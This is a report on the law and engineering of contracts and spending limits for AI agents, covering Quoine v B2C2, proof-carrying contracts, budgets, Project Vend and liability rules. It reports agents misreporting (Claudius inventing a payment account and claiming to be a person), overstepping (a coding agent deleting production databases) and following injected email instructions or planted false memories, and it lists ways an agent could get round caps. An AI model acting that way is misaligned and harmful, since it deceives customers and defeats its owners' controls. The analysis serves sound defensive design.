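In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that programs had made at a price no person would have accepted. According to the judgment, Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these offers. The program stopped working, and the remaining offers ran low over the next six days.

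Because of the shortage, the exchange's software flagged two customers who might not be able to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Meanwhile, a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, had too few offers to calculate a price, so it used one that its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the 12 or so it would have received at the market price.

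Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, such a mistake can make a contract void if it concerns a basic term and the other side actually knew of it. If the other side did not know but ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside, provided that side behaved unconscionably.

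Four of the five judges upheld the trades. They found that both programs had worked as designed, and that the customers' mistake was to assume the exchange would function properly, not to misunderstand a term. In case they were wrong about this, they also considered what B2C2 had known. A program that always gives the same output for the same input does only what its programmer set it to do, so they looked at what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody who was mistaken would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to exploit this. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2, and that he learned of Quoine's failure only after the trades.

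The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the trades to be undone. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which showed that he had recognised at once that something was badly wrong. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have let the court set the contracts aside rather than treat them as void from the start. This would have protected anyone who had innocently bought the bitcoin from B2C2 in the meantime.

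The majority's test protects traders from having their deals reopened with hindsight. But it's very hard for the mistaken side to meet, because it requires a programmer to have thought about, or overlooked, a specific kind of error long before it happened. It also favours programmers who don't think much about how someone might come to accept their prices.

### Whose knowledge counts when a language model agrees

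The majority could trace B2C2's price back to the person who had typed it in. A court can't do the same if the wholesaler's agent is a language model and accepts the $1.80 quote. The model's developer doesn't know about the order, and the wholesaler's owner only asked for translations under $200 and may have been asleep when the agent accepted. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore law, asks whose mental state should count in such a case. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

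A court might look at the logs of the wholesaler's agent. Suppose the agent wrote, "The seller has probably misplaced a decimal point, so accept before it notices." Courts often treat a human employee's knowledge as the employer's, and they could extend this to software, which would make the log strong evidence against the wholesaler. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its decision, and a rule that relied on logs would give firms a reason not to keep them.

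Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have thought, whatever went on inside the software. UNCITRAL's optional article similarly depends on what the other party could reasonably be expected to know, but it doesn't specify when that party must know it. B2C2 could have argued that it knew nothing until the trades were complete, and Quoine could have pointed to the email. For language models, a test of this kind looks more practical than trying to find the right mind to examine, though it means some surprising but honest bargains will end up in court.

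### Connecting the legal text to the program

To apply any of these rules, a court needs to know what the parties agreed. A Ricardian contract helps with this by tying a legal text to data or code that software can process. Ian Grigg introduced the idea in 1996 as part of a payment system called Ricardo. For the translation order, it could work like this:

1. The two sides write an agreement that people can read, with labels for the details that software needs, such as the price and the deadline.
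2. Both sides sign it digitally.
3. Software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the text.
4. The escrow program and each payment record include this hash.
5. If there is a dispute, either side can produce the text, recompute the hash and show that this text belongs to this payment.

The hash proves that the text is unchanged, but not that the program does what the text requires. If the text and the program set different deadlines, as in the Friday example, the hash still matches. The agreement therefore needs a clause stating which one prevails. If the text prevails, the translation firm can sue for money that the program has already sent back. If the program prevails, the firm has lost a day that the text appeared to give it.

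In June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai announced a deal between two AI agents that was meant to be a contract of this kind. According to the companies' account in Unchained, the agents negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms for a logo, with a single milestone. They signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the signed document to a smart contract on Shodai's system. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said the deal wasn't scripted and that he had given the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

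People had done a good deal of preparation. Conder had set the goal, ClawBank's business is to supply agents with companies, bank accounts and digital wallets, and Shodai had built the system that turned the agreement into a running program. Both agents also appear to have been ClawBank's, so they weren't independent parties. If the account is accurate, agents can fill in and sign a simple agreement on a system built for that. An agreement to make a logo, with one milestone, leaves little room for the kind of gap in terms that people take to court.

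The Legal Context Protocol, or LCP, is a more modest scheme that could apply to many more transactions. Its stewards are Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, which runs arbitrations for a fee and so has an interest in agents' contracts naming a way to resolve disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, from 24 June 2026, describes how it works:

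1. A seller publishes its terms where agents can find them. The terms can include the governing law and a procedure for disputes.
2. Before it commits, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms for this transaction and checks that their fingerprint matches the one in the seller's quote.
3. If the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, and the payment record includes the fingerprint.
4. Each side keeps its own copy of the terms.
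5. In a later dispute or audit, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

LCP doesn't need a blockchain, and it neither approves nor blocks payments. An AP2 mandate is evidence of what the principal authorised, and LCP adds evidence of the terms that came with the payment. Its stewards state that it "does not make an agreement enforceable". It can prove which agreement a court would have to consider, but the court must still decide whether the agent had authority, whether the terms are lawful and what they mean. The fourth step matters because nobody can reconstruct a text from its fingerprint. If both sides lose their copies, the record proves only that some terms existed.

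### The case for letting the code decide

Some blockchain users would rather not involve courts. Their view, often called "code is law", is that parties who put money into a program have agreed to whatever the program does. This has some advantages for AI agents, which can read a program and simulate its results before committing any money but can't do the same with a judge's decision. The *Quoine* litigation shows how hard judges can be to predict. It took almost three years, the judges disagreed about the proper test, and the appeal left the amount of damages open. The Singapore Court of Appeal also gave weight to certainty, reasoning that the traders had chosen to let their programs make the contracts and hadn't bargained for a right to review the results.

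Finality is also cheap. Suppose the escrow program produces an unfair result in one $180 order out of 200. If the seller bears the whole loss, it loses an average of 90 cents per order, which it can add to its price. A lawsuit over a single order would cost far more than $180. The program also works the same way for a seller whose local courts are slow or corrupt, or whose country doesn't enforce foreign judgments. Such a seller may have no realistic way to make the deal without the program, even though the code is imperfect.

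The 90-cent figure, however, depends on errors being accidental. If agents can read a program to predict its results, they can also read it to find results that its author didn't intend, and they will look hardest where the most money is at stake. A buyer that discovers how to get a refund after delivery will do so on every order, so the seller's average loss could approach the full price. Agreeing to run a program is also weak evidence of agreeing to a flaw that neither side had noticed. Responding to the argument that Quoine could have written better terms, Mance observed that people could protect themselves against most mistakes and deceptions with better contracts, but that the law offers relief anyway.

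*Quoine* also shows that finality can depend on courts. The exchange's terms said the trades were irreversible, but Quoine reversed them in its own database within a day, and B2C2 had to sue to enforce the terms. Reversing a transfer is much harder on a public blockchain, but a court may still order the recipient to repay the money.

The argument for treating a program's result as final is therefore strongest when the sums are small, the program is simple and well tested, and both sides are businesses that could have refused the deal. The wholesaler and the translation firm could agree that the result is final for orders under $200, and name an arbitrator and a governing law for larger ones. Even then, the clause might not protect a seller that lied to win a small order, since courts in many countries don't let parties exclude liability for their own fraud.

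## How far contracts can limit an erratic agent

Courts deal with a bad bargain after somebody has made it, but the garden-tool wholesaler would rather have an agent that can't make the worst bargains at all. Suppose the agent tries to pay an unknown firm $3,000 for the translations that should have cost $180. It may have misread a quote, or read a web page on which an attacker had hidden an instruction to pay this firm. Or it may be serving the interests of the company that supplied it, which earns a commission on the sale.

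A misreading calls for a better model or clearer instructions, hidden text calls for a filter on what the agent reads, and a secret commission calls for a different supplier. But outsiders can rarely tell quickly which of these caused the $3,000 payment, and the money might be gone before they find out. An account that refuses every payment above $200 stops the payment in all three cases, without anyone having to identify the cause first. Like Chan and colleagues, Allen and colleagues want such defences in the system around the agent, because they expect guardrails on the model to prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy.

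An outside limit works only if every action of the kind it covers must pass through the mechanism that checks it. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described this principle, called complete mediation, in 1975. A second bank card lets the agent get around the limit. If a supplier gives the agent 30 days' credit, the agent can run up a bill without making a payment. If the agent can log in to the account as an administrator, it can raise its own limit. It could also ask the bookkeeper to pay from a different account. The wholesaler therefore has to keep the passwords and settings away from the agent, tell suppliers not to give it credit, and apply the same limit when the agent asks a person to pay.

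### Caps, approved recipients and revocation

A programmable account applies its owner's rules to each payment before releasing the money. It can be a bank account, a payment card or a smart contract. A signed mandate can state the same rules, but somebody still has to enforce them.

The simplest rule is a cap. Suppose the wholesaler lets its agent spend $200 in any period of 24 hours. An attacker takes control of the agent, and the owner notices and revokes its access 60 hours later. The attacker can spend $200 at once, $200 after 24 hours and $200 after 48 hours. The next $200 would become available only after 72 hours, so the wholesaler loses at most $600. In general:

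greatest loss = cap × (hours until revocation ÷ 24, rounded up)

Small differences in the rule matter. If the allowance resets at midnight instead, an attacker who starts at 23:00 on Monday can spend $200 on each of four days before the owner revokes access at 11:00 on Thursday, for a total of $800 in the same 60 hours.

Separate caps also add up. If the wholesaler runs ten agents, each with its own $200 cap, and the same hidden text hijacks them all, the maximum loss rises to $6,000. A single cap shared by all ten would keep it at $600. For a shared cap to work, the account needs one up-to-date record of what the agents have spent. If two agents each ask for $150 at the same moment, and the account checks both requests against the full allowance, $300 leaves the account. To prevent this, the account has to reserve the money for one request before it checks the next.

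An expiry date works even if nobody notices the problem, unlike revocation. If the agent's authority had expired after 36 hours, the loss from one agent would have been at most $400. A list of approved recipients can stop the agent from sending money straight to the attacker. However, the attacker could still make the agent order hedge trimmers from an approved supplier for delivery to a stranger's address, so the supplier also needs a list of approved addresses.

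These rules can't stop a bad purchase that complies with them. If the agent pays an approved translation firm $180 for texts that turn out to be in Spanish, the payment meets every condition. The $4,800 purchase of a web address was also within its $5,000 limit. A lower cap would reduce such losses, but it would also block more good orders. One translation order already uses nearly all of the $200 daily cap.

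### A proof for every call

An account can easily check whether a payment exceeds a cap, but many other conditions are harder to turn into rules. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, October 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. It's easy to say that the car must not crash, but hard to list every situation in which braking or steering could cause a crash. Anyone writing rules about permitted actions has to anticipate these situations. Rules that are too loose allow harm, and rules that are too strict block safe actions.

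Their framework, PC2, leaves this work to the agent. The parties state what must remain true, and the agent has to prove that each action keeps it true:

1. The two sides sign a formal contract. Besides the goal whose proof releases the escrow, it contains clauses that must hold at every instant and conditions for ending the contract early.
2. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a closed-off computing environment. The Airlock holds the escrow, the passwords and any sensitive documents. The agent can act on the outside world only through the contract's tools, such as one that books a hotel room.
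3. To use a tool, the agent submits the request, known as a call, together with a proof that the clauses will hold throughout.
4. The Airlock itself works out the exact statement that the agent has to prove, and a small program called the checker verifies the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise it sends the agent an error message, and the agent can correct the proof or choose another action.

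Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The agent can use any other software to find a proof, because the checker accepts only valid proofs, regardless of their source. A report from the computer's hardware also lets both sides confirm which software the Airlock is running, so they don't have to trust the company that hosts it.

The proof relies on a model of each tool, meaning a description of every state that a call might bring about. For a hotel booking, these states include a confirmation, a refusal, and the period when the request is on its way and nobody knows the answer. The model also has to allow for changes that the call doesn't cause, such as a price rise while the agent waits. If *s* is the state before the call and *s′* is any state during or after it, the agent has to prove this:

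for every *s* that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, and every *s′* that the model allows from *s*, the clauses hold in *s′*

The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one *s′*. Otherwise, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, since a statement about every possible outcome is true when there are no outcomes.

Preparing a proof takes time, and the situation may change in the meantime. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine that takes a new reading of the situation and can correct a problem or end the contract. The agent specifies how many of these control steps its proof should remain valid for, and must show that the call would still be safe after any changes those steps allow. If the proof arrives too late, or the agent has made another call since, the agent must prepare a new one.

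### A family trip with a 2,000-euro limit

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi illustrate the framework with a travel contract. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate. And it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model produces this rating from photos and reviews, using a prompt both sides have agreed on.

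Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book another suitable hotel for 1,100. The total would be 2,000 euros, which the clause allows, so the agent can prove that the booking is safe. At 1,101 euros, the total would be 2,001 and the statement the agent has to prove would be false, so no valid proof would exist. The requested amount has to cover the highest possible charge. If the room costs 1,095 euros and the hotel may add a fee of up to 10, the agent has to request 1,105, and the call fails.

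The same logic applies when a payment request gets no answer. In the payment software that Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi describe, the Airlock records each payment instruction before sending it, and keeps the entry even if the request times out, because the provider may still charge for it. If the agent requests 600 euros and gets no reply, the contract counts 1,500 euros as committed. The agent can try again only if another 600 euros fits within the budget, and here it doesn't. This may block a good booking, but it prevents the agent from exceeding the budget by paying twice after a slow confirmation.

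In the example session, the agency's agent behaves badly. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, which is recorded and returned when it asks again. It then downloads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and tries to do so. The Airlock rejects this call too, because the address isn't the consulate's. It can reject both calls without detecting the commission or the trick in the email.

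The agency risks only its work here. The family has put a separate 300 euros in escrow as the agency's fee. Once the agent proves that it booked all three nights and that the consulate granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. The family therefore can't take the trip and withhold the fee by staying silent, as a buyer could in a simple escrow. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass without this proof, the Airlock refunds the 300 euros, even if the agency did its part well.

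The trip can fail even if every clause holds. If the agent spends 900 euros on the first night and 1,100 on the second, it has nothing left for the third and can't reach the goal. The family gets its escrow back at the deadline, but it may still have to pay 2,000 euros for the two rooms unless the hotels accept cancellations.

### What the guarantees depend on

The main theorem is that once a contract has started, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. This follows because the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and each operation that begins in such a state keeps them true throughout. A second theorem covers the possible outcomes of a contract in the standard form. It may never start because its opening conditions don't hold. Otherwise, the Airlock can settle it only when the goal holds, and can terminate it only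 when one of the agreed conditions applies.

These two results concern the Airlock's records, but further theorems extend them to the outside world, to every possible agent, and to contracts that combine separately tested parts, such as payments and bookings. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock must begin either settlement or termination by then. All of these results depend on seven assumptions.

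| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs. | A bug lets a false proof through. |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that the tool can really lead to. | A booking service adds a fee that the model leaves out. |
| Start and control | The control routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and keeps them true between calls. | The routine waits too long to begin the refund, and the deadline passes. |
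| Execution | The Airlock follows its specification and runs exactly the call that the proof covers. | Somebody changes the amount after the check. |
| Fidelity | The records continue to describe the world correctly. | A hotel cancels a room that the records list as reserved. |
| Adequacy | If the records satisfy the clauses and the goal, the parties have what they wanted. | The contract names no town, so three rooms in three different towns would satisfy it. |
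| Isolation | The agent can act only through calls that the Airlock runs. | The agent also has the password to the family's hotel account. |

The first four are enough for the theorem about the clauses, and fidelity and adequacy connect the records to the world. The combination theorem also requires that using one part not cause changes that another part's model leaves out.

PC2 achieves complete mediation through isolation. This lets developers test each tool once and then use it with any agent, including a malicious one, rather than having to predict everything a particular agent might do outside the Airlock's control while a tool is running. Isolation doesn't restrain anyone else, though. No proof by the agent can stop a hotel employee from leaking the family's address, and if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company sees whatever the agent sees.

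Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments, and published them with the code. This is good reason to believe the theorems follow from the assumptions, but it is no evidence that a real booking service matches its model, or that a family would notice the missing town before signing.

They also haven't tested the framework in use. The travel session is a hypothetical example with simplified proofs. They say an evaluation would have to measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents can find proofs before they expire, and whether the system completes useful work at an acceptable cost. A system that rejected every call would satisfy all the clauses, so the share of jobs it completes matters as much as the number of violations. For simple budgets, the proofs are mostly arithmetic,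 which existing software can handle. Harder clauses may need a lot of searching, and no general method can decide every statement the language can express. The framework so far covers only one agent under one contract, so it doesn't deal with the wholesaler's ten agents.

### Budgets for computing time

Agents can waste money without buying anything. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anybody noticed. The model provider sent a bill for $47,000. The system had no budget and no rule for when to stop.

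Ye and Tan propose a contract with seven parts: the input, the output, the skills that the agent may use, resource limits, a time limit, criteria for success and conditions for stopping. The resource limits might allow 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), ten web searches and $5 of outside costs. The contract ends if the agent reaches any one of these limits. The list of skills restricts the kinds of action the agent may take, so an agent hired to analyse data can't make payments, even if it has access to payment software.

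If spending was steady, the $47,000 loop cost about $178 an hour, so a $500 budget would have stopped it in less than three hours. When one agent passes work to others, Ye and Tan also require their combined budgets to stay within the original one. Four agents on a $500 job would share the $500, whereas with separate caps each added agent raises the total.

Telling an agent to stay within a budget doesn't ensure that it will. Ye and Tan cite research in which language models often exceeded tight token limits. In their four experiments, contracts reduced token use by 90% in repetitive tasks and made it far more predictable, and no group of agents exceeded its shared budget. They also found a trade-off between quality and resources, so part of the reduction may come from lower-quality work.

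An agent can still exceed the budget limit, because the system learns how many tokens a call used only after the call ends. If an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget and starts a call that turns out to cost 40 cents, the total comes to $5.30. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* also distinguishes between stopping the next call and preventing an overrun during the current one. To enforce a strict limit, the system would have to reserve the highest possible cost before each call. The published rules are also unclear at the boundary, since an agent that has spent exactly $5 is within the limit under one formula and in violation under another.

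### Permissions that depend on test results

Most caps are guesses about how far an owner should trust an agent. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes basing them on three tests of how an agent behaves under pressure. The tests check whether the agent still obeys constraints when its instructions are shortened, whether it accepts invented facts, and whether it changes its position when there are good ethical reasons to do so. Its lowest level on any of the three determines what it may do, from small pre-approved tasks up to hiring other agents and modifying itself.

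Suppose an agent needs at least 0.5 on every test for a $200 ceiling and at least 0.7 on every test for a $2,000 ceiling. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets the $200 ceiling, because its lowest score sets the limit. If it raises the 0.6 to 0.8, it gets $2,000. Baxi would also let each score decay until the agent is tested again. At 1% a day, 0.8 falls below 0.7 within two weeks, and the ceiling drops back to $200. Random tests in the meantime would catch some agents whose performance drops sooner. A change to the model would cancel its certificate at once, which would prevent ratings from describing software no longer in use.

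An agent could hire only agents that hold a sufficient certificate of their own, and it would be liable for their violations. This would stop a highly rated agent from lending its permissions to an untested one.

Baxi proves that an agent's financial "exposure" can't exceed its ceiling, but defines exposure as only the sum of the penalties in the agent's contracts. An agent with a $50 penalty could delete a customer database worth $50,000 and still be within its ceiling. The proof also assumes that something enforces the ceilings, and Baxi leaves the choice of mechanism to later work.

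Another of Baxi's theorems, that average safety never falls as the economy grows, doesn't hold as stated. Suppose the only agent in the economy has a lowest score of 0.9 and an exposure of $2,000. A newcomer with a lowest score of 0.5 and an exposure of $200 then joins. The average, weighted by exposure, falls from 0.90 to about 0.86, although both agents are within their ceilings. Baxi's proof shows only that the newcomer adds a positive amount to the total, which isn't enough to keep the average from falling.

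The case for testing robustness separately from ability rests largely on Baxi's own earlier tests. In one of them, resistance to invented facts had almost no correlation with model size (0.08). But that test included only nine models, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.7. Nobody has tried the whole scheme in a market or a simulation. The scheme also covers only tasks whose results a machine can verify, so it would exclude the wholesaler's translations.

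### An AI shopkeeper that sold at a loss

Some of the clearest evidence of how an erratic commercial agent behaves comes from a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system, while people restocked the shelves.

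Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes that it was going to sell for less than it had paid. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, and let people talk it into further discounts and free items. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie.

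Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything. The shop now rarely had a week with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London.

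Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Cash announced that nothing could sell at a margin below 50% and that every financial decision needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business may have improved despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Unlike Cash's announcement, a checkout that refused any price below a 50% margin would have limited Claudius from outside the model.

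Customers still found new tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cash's terms covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, and the shop would pay the difference if the price rose. If onions had reached $2 a pound, the shop would have owed 400 × ($2.00 − $0.65) = $540. A cap on payments wouldn't have stopped the agents from signing, because no money was due that day.

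Project Vend wasn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions around the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Many of the customers were employees who enjoyed misleading the agent, and by the second phase they had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Claudius also couldn't make purchases directly, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person first. The project therefore can't show how much an agent would have wasted with full control of an account.

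Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported in June that the experiment had evolved into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Stores usually have commitments such as rent and wages, which a daily cap on card payments doesn't measure.

### Which failures a contract would have stopped

Claudius's customers misled it in conversation, but an attacker can also plant false records in an agent's memory. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) demonstrates this on ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that can hold and send cryptocurrency. These agents store records of past transactions and consult them before acting. An attacker who adds a false record can make a new request look like one the agent has carried out before. A defence that worked against simple hidden instructions didn't stop this attack. A false record planted in a chat on Discord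 could also affect a user on another platform, X.

An account with a list of approved recipients would block a transfer to the attacker even if the agent believed its false memories. But the owner has to keep the list outside the agent's memory. If the agent can add recipients itself, the attacker only has to plant a record that the new address belongs to a trusted supplier.

| What went wrong | Effect of a limit | Why |
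|---|---|---|
| The shop sold metal cubes below cost. | Prevented | A checkout could refuse any price below the recorded cost. A cap on purchases would only have made the batch smaller. |
| Customers talked the agent into discounts and free items. | Capped | A weekly limit on discounts would contain the loss, but customers could still talk the agent into using all of it. |
| The agent gave customers an invented payment account. | Missed | The customers' money never passed through the shop's account, so no rule there applied to it. |
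| The agent passed up $100 for a $15 six-pack. | Missed | A limit can block a bad deal, but it can't make the agent take a good one. |
| The agents were ready to sign the onion contract. | Missed by a payment cap | A rule that allowed only listed types of contract would have prevented it. |
| The agent claimed to be a person in a blazer. | Missed | No payment or contract was involved. |
| Two research agents ran up a $47,000 bill. | Capped | A budget would have ended the loop within hours. |
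| False memories made an agent send cryptocurrency to an attacker. | Prevented or capped | A protected list of recipients would stop the transfer. A spending cap alone would limit the loss. |

Each failure that a contract could have prevented needed a specific rule that somebody had to think of in advance. A shop owner might think to forbid sales below cost, but few would think of a rule about onions. Broad rules, such as a short list of permitted contracts, prevent more unforeseen failures but also block unusual deals that would have been profitable. A total budget requires the least foresight because it limits the loss however the agent spends the money. But a limit on payments doesn't prevent unauthorised access to computers, which accounted for the most serious incidents involving AI agents in 2026.

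## Bonds, fines and insurance when an agent causes harm

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, the backups were also lost, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token with too many permissions, and nobody had attacked it.

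A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. The prospect of a penalty might have made somebody check the token beforehand (deterrence), and money afterwards would have helped to rebuild the data (compensation). A fine deters whoever expects to pay it, but the money usually goes to the state rather than the victim. Insurance compensates the victim but can make the insured party less careful. A bond can both deter and compensate, up to its size. Because the money is already locked up, the victim doesn't have to find the offender or rely on its solvency.

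### Whether a penalty reaches the agent

Losing a bond deters an AI agent only if the agent's objective includes the loss. When an escrow program takes the money, the language model does not change, and the agent may have no information about the bond. In that case the bond works through the people who lose the money: the principal who gave the instructions, the operator who runs the agent, or the developer who built it. They can issue an access token with fewer permissions, pay for a better model or stop using the agent.

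Researchers have built agents that respond to penalties. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Before each game, one agent could propose a contract that moved reward between the players based on their actions, and any other agent could veto it.

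Their simplest game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3, so each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. If they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5, each loses 1.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better by 0.5 whatever the other does.

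They tried contracts in five games, with two, four and eight agents, and compared the total reward with that of a single controller trained to run all the agents.

| Game | The conflict | What the contract moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting pays each agent but hurts the group | A payment from defectors to the others | Reached the best possible total at all three sizes |
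| Public Goods | Everyone gains from investment, but each agent prefers the others to invest | A payment for investing too little | Ordinary training with contracts did well, but a more elaborate method fell behind the controller |
| Harvest | Apples regrow slowly if agents pick them where few are left | A payment for picking in sparse areas | At least matched the controller, except with two agents |
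| Cleanup | Apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns nothing | A payment for each piece of waste removed | At least matched the controller |
| Emergency Merge | Cars in front delay an ambulance | A payment from the ambulance to cars that let it pass | About equal to the controller |

Two-agent Harvest had enough room for both agents, and agents trained separately without contracts did best. For the harder games, Christoffersen and colleagues trained the agents in two stages. The agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept.

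They also proved that if one agent makes the proposal and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, selfish play leads to the highest possible total reward. However, the proposer can keep the whole gain, and the result can fail if several agents may propose. The researchers wrote the possible contracts for each game by hand. More importantly, the transfers changed the agents' reward directly, so an agent couldn't break a contract or hide its money. Losing a bond affects a commercial agent differently, since its training has usually ended before anyone signs the deal.

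Language-model agents have since played similar games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models or settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on four social dilemmas. The models proposed contracts with payments between players and voted on them, and the software then enforced the winning contract. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7% with no mechanism, 80% with contracts, and 59% when they played the same partner repeatedly. When partners changed but their past conduct was visible, the models scored only 23 to 32%, which is discouraging for markets that rely on reputation registers.

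Weaker models gained less, and GPT-4o averaged 45% with contracts. The researchers had also told every model to maximise its own points, so a transfer of points directly affected its assigned goal. A shopping agent whose instructions mention only translations may treat its operator's bond differently. Negotiating a suitable contract can also be difficult. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that self-interested language-model agents performed poorly in bargaining tasks where the parties' positions were unequal.

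Other experiments suggest that models may not respond to the size of a penalty. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models contributed to a shared fund meant to avert a collective loss. Several models ranked their choices correctly when asked, and changed the ranking as the risk changed, but went on contributing the same amount. Most contributed roughly their fair share even when there was no risk. If commercial agents behave like this, doubling a fine may not change what they do.

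Instructions can have more effect. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, the share of episodes in which agents broke their agreements fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when prompts told them not to or described institutional incentives, but the agents also earned considerably less. Operators therefore have a reason to write such prompts if they could lose a bond, and to leave them out if they profit from breaches.

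### When the offender can't pay

Deterrence works only if the operator has enough to lose. As an example with this report's own figures, suppose an agent can cause $10,000 of harm, and the operator can spend $50 on a check that lowers the chance of that harm by two percentage points.

| | Operator liable for the full $10,000 | Liability capped at a $1,000 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from the check | 2% × $10,000 = $200 | 2% × $1,000 = $20 |
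| Cost of the check | $50 | $50 |
| Does the operator gain by checking? | Yes, by $150 | No, it loses $30 |

The check is worth making in both cases, because it prevents $200 of expected harm for $50. But under the cap, the operator saves money by skipping it. The operator breaks even when it has $50 ÷ 2% = $2,500 at stake. A bond slightly above that would make the check worthwhile for the operator, but a victim could still have nearly $7,500 in uncompensated losses.

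Lawyers call an offender judgment-proof when it can't pay what a court awards. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care and take on too many risky activities. Suppose the check costs $50 and reduces the chance of a $10,000 harm from 3% to 1%, and the job earns the operator $100. Even with the check, the job costs $150 on average, including $100 in expected harm, so nobody should do it. But an operator with only $1,000 at stake expects to lose just $30 if it skips the check, so it skips the check and accepts the job.

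Whether the operator runs the check also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the operator pays whenever the agent causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it didn't take proper care, so running the check removes its liability. Suppose the operator has $2,000. Under strict liability, skipping the check costs it 3% × $2,000 = $60 on average, while checking costs $50 + 1% × $2,000 = $70, so it skips. Under negligence, checking costs $50 and skipping still costs $60, so it checks. A bond that a program pays out whenever an agent breaks a rule works like strict liability. Getting the advantage of negligence would require someone to judge whether the operator had been careful.

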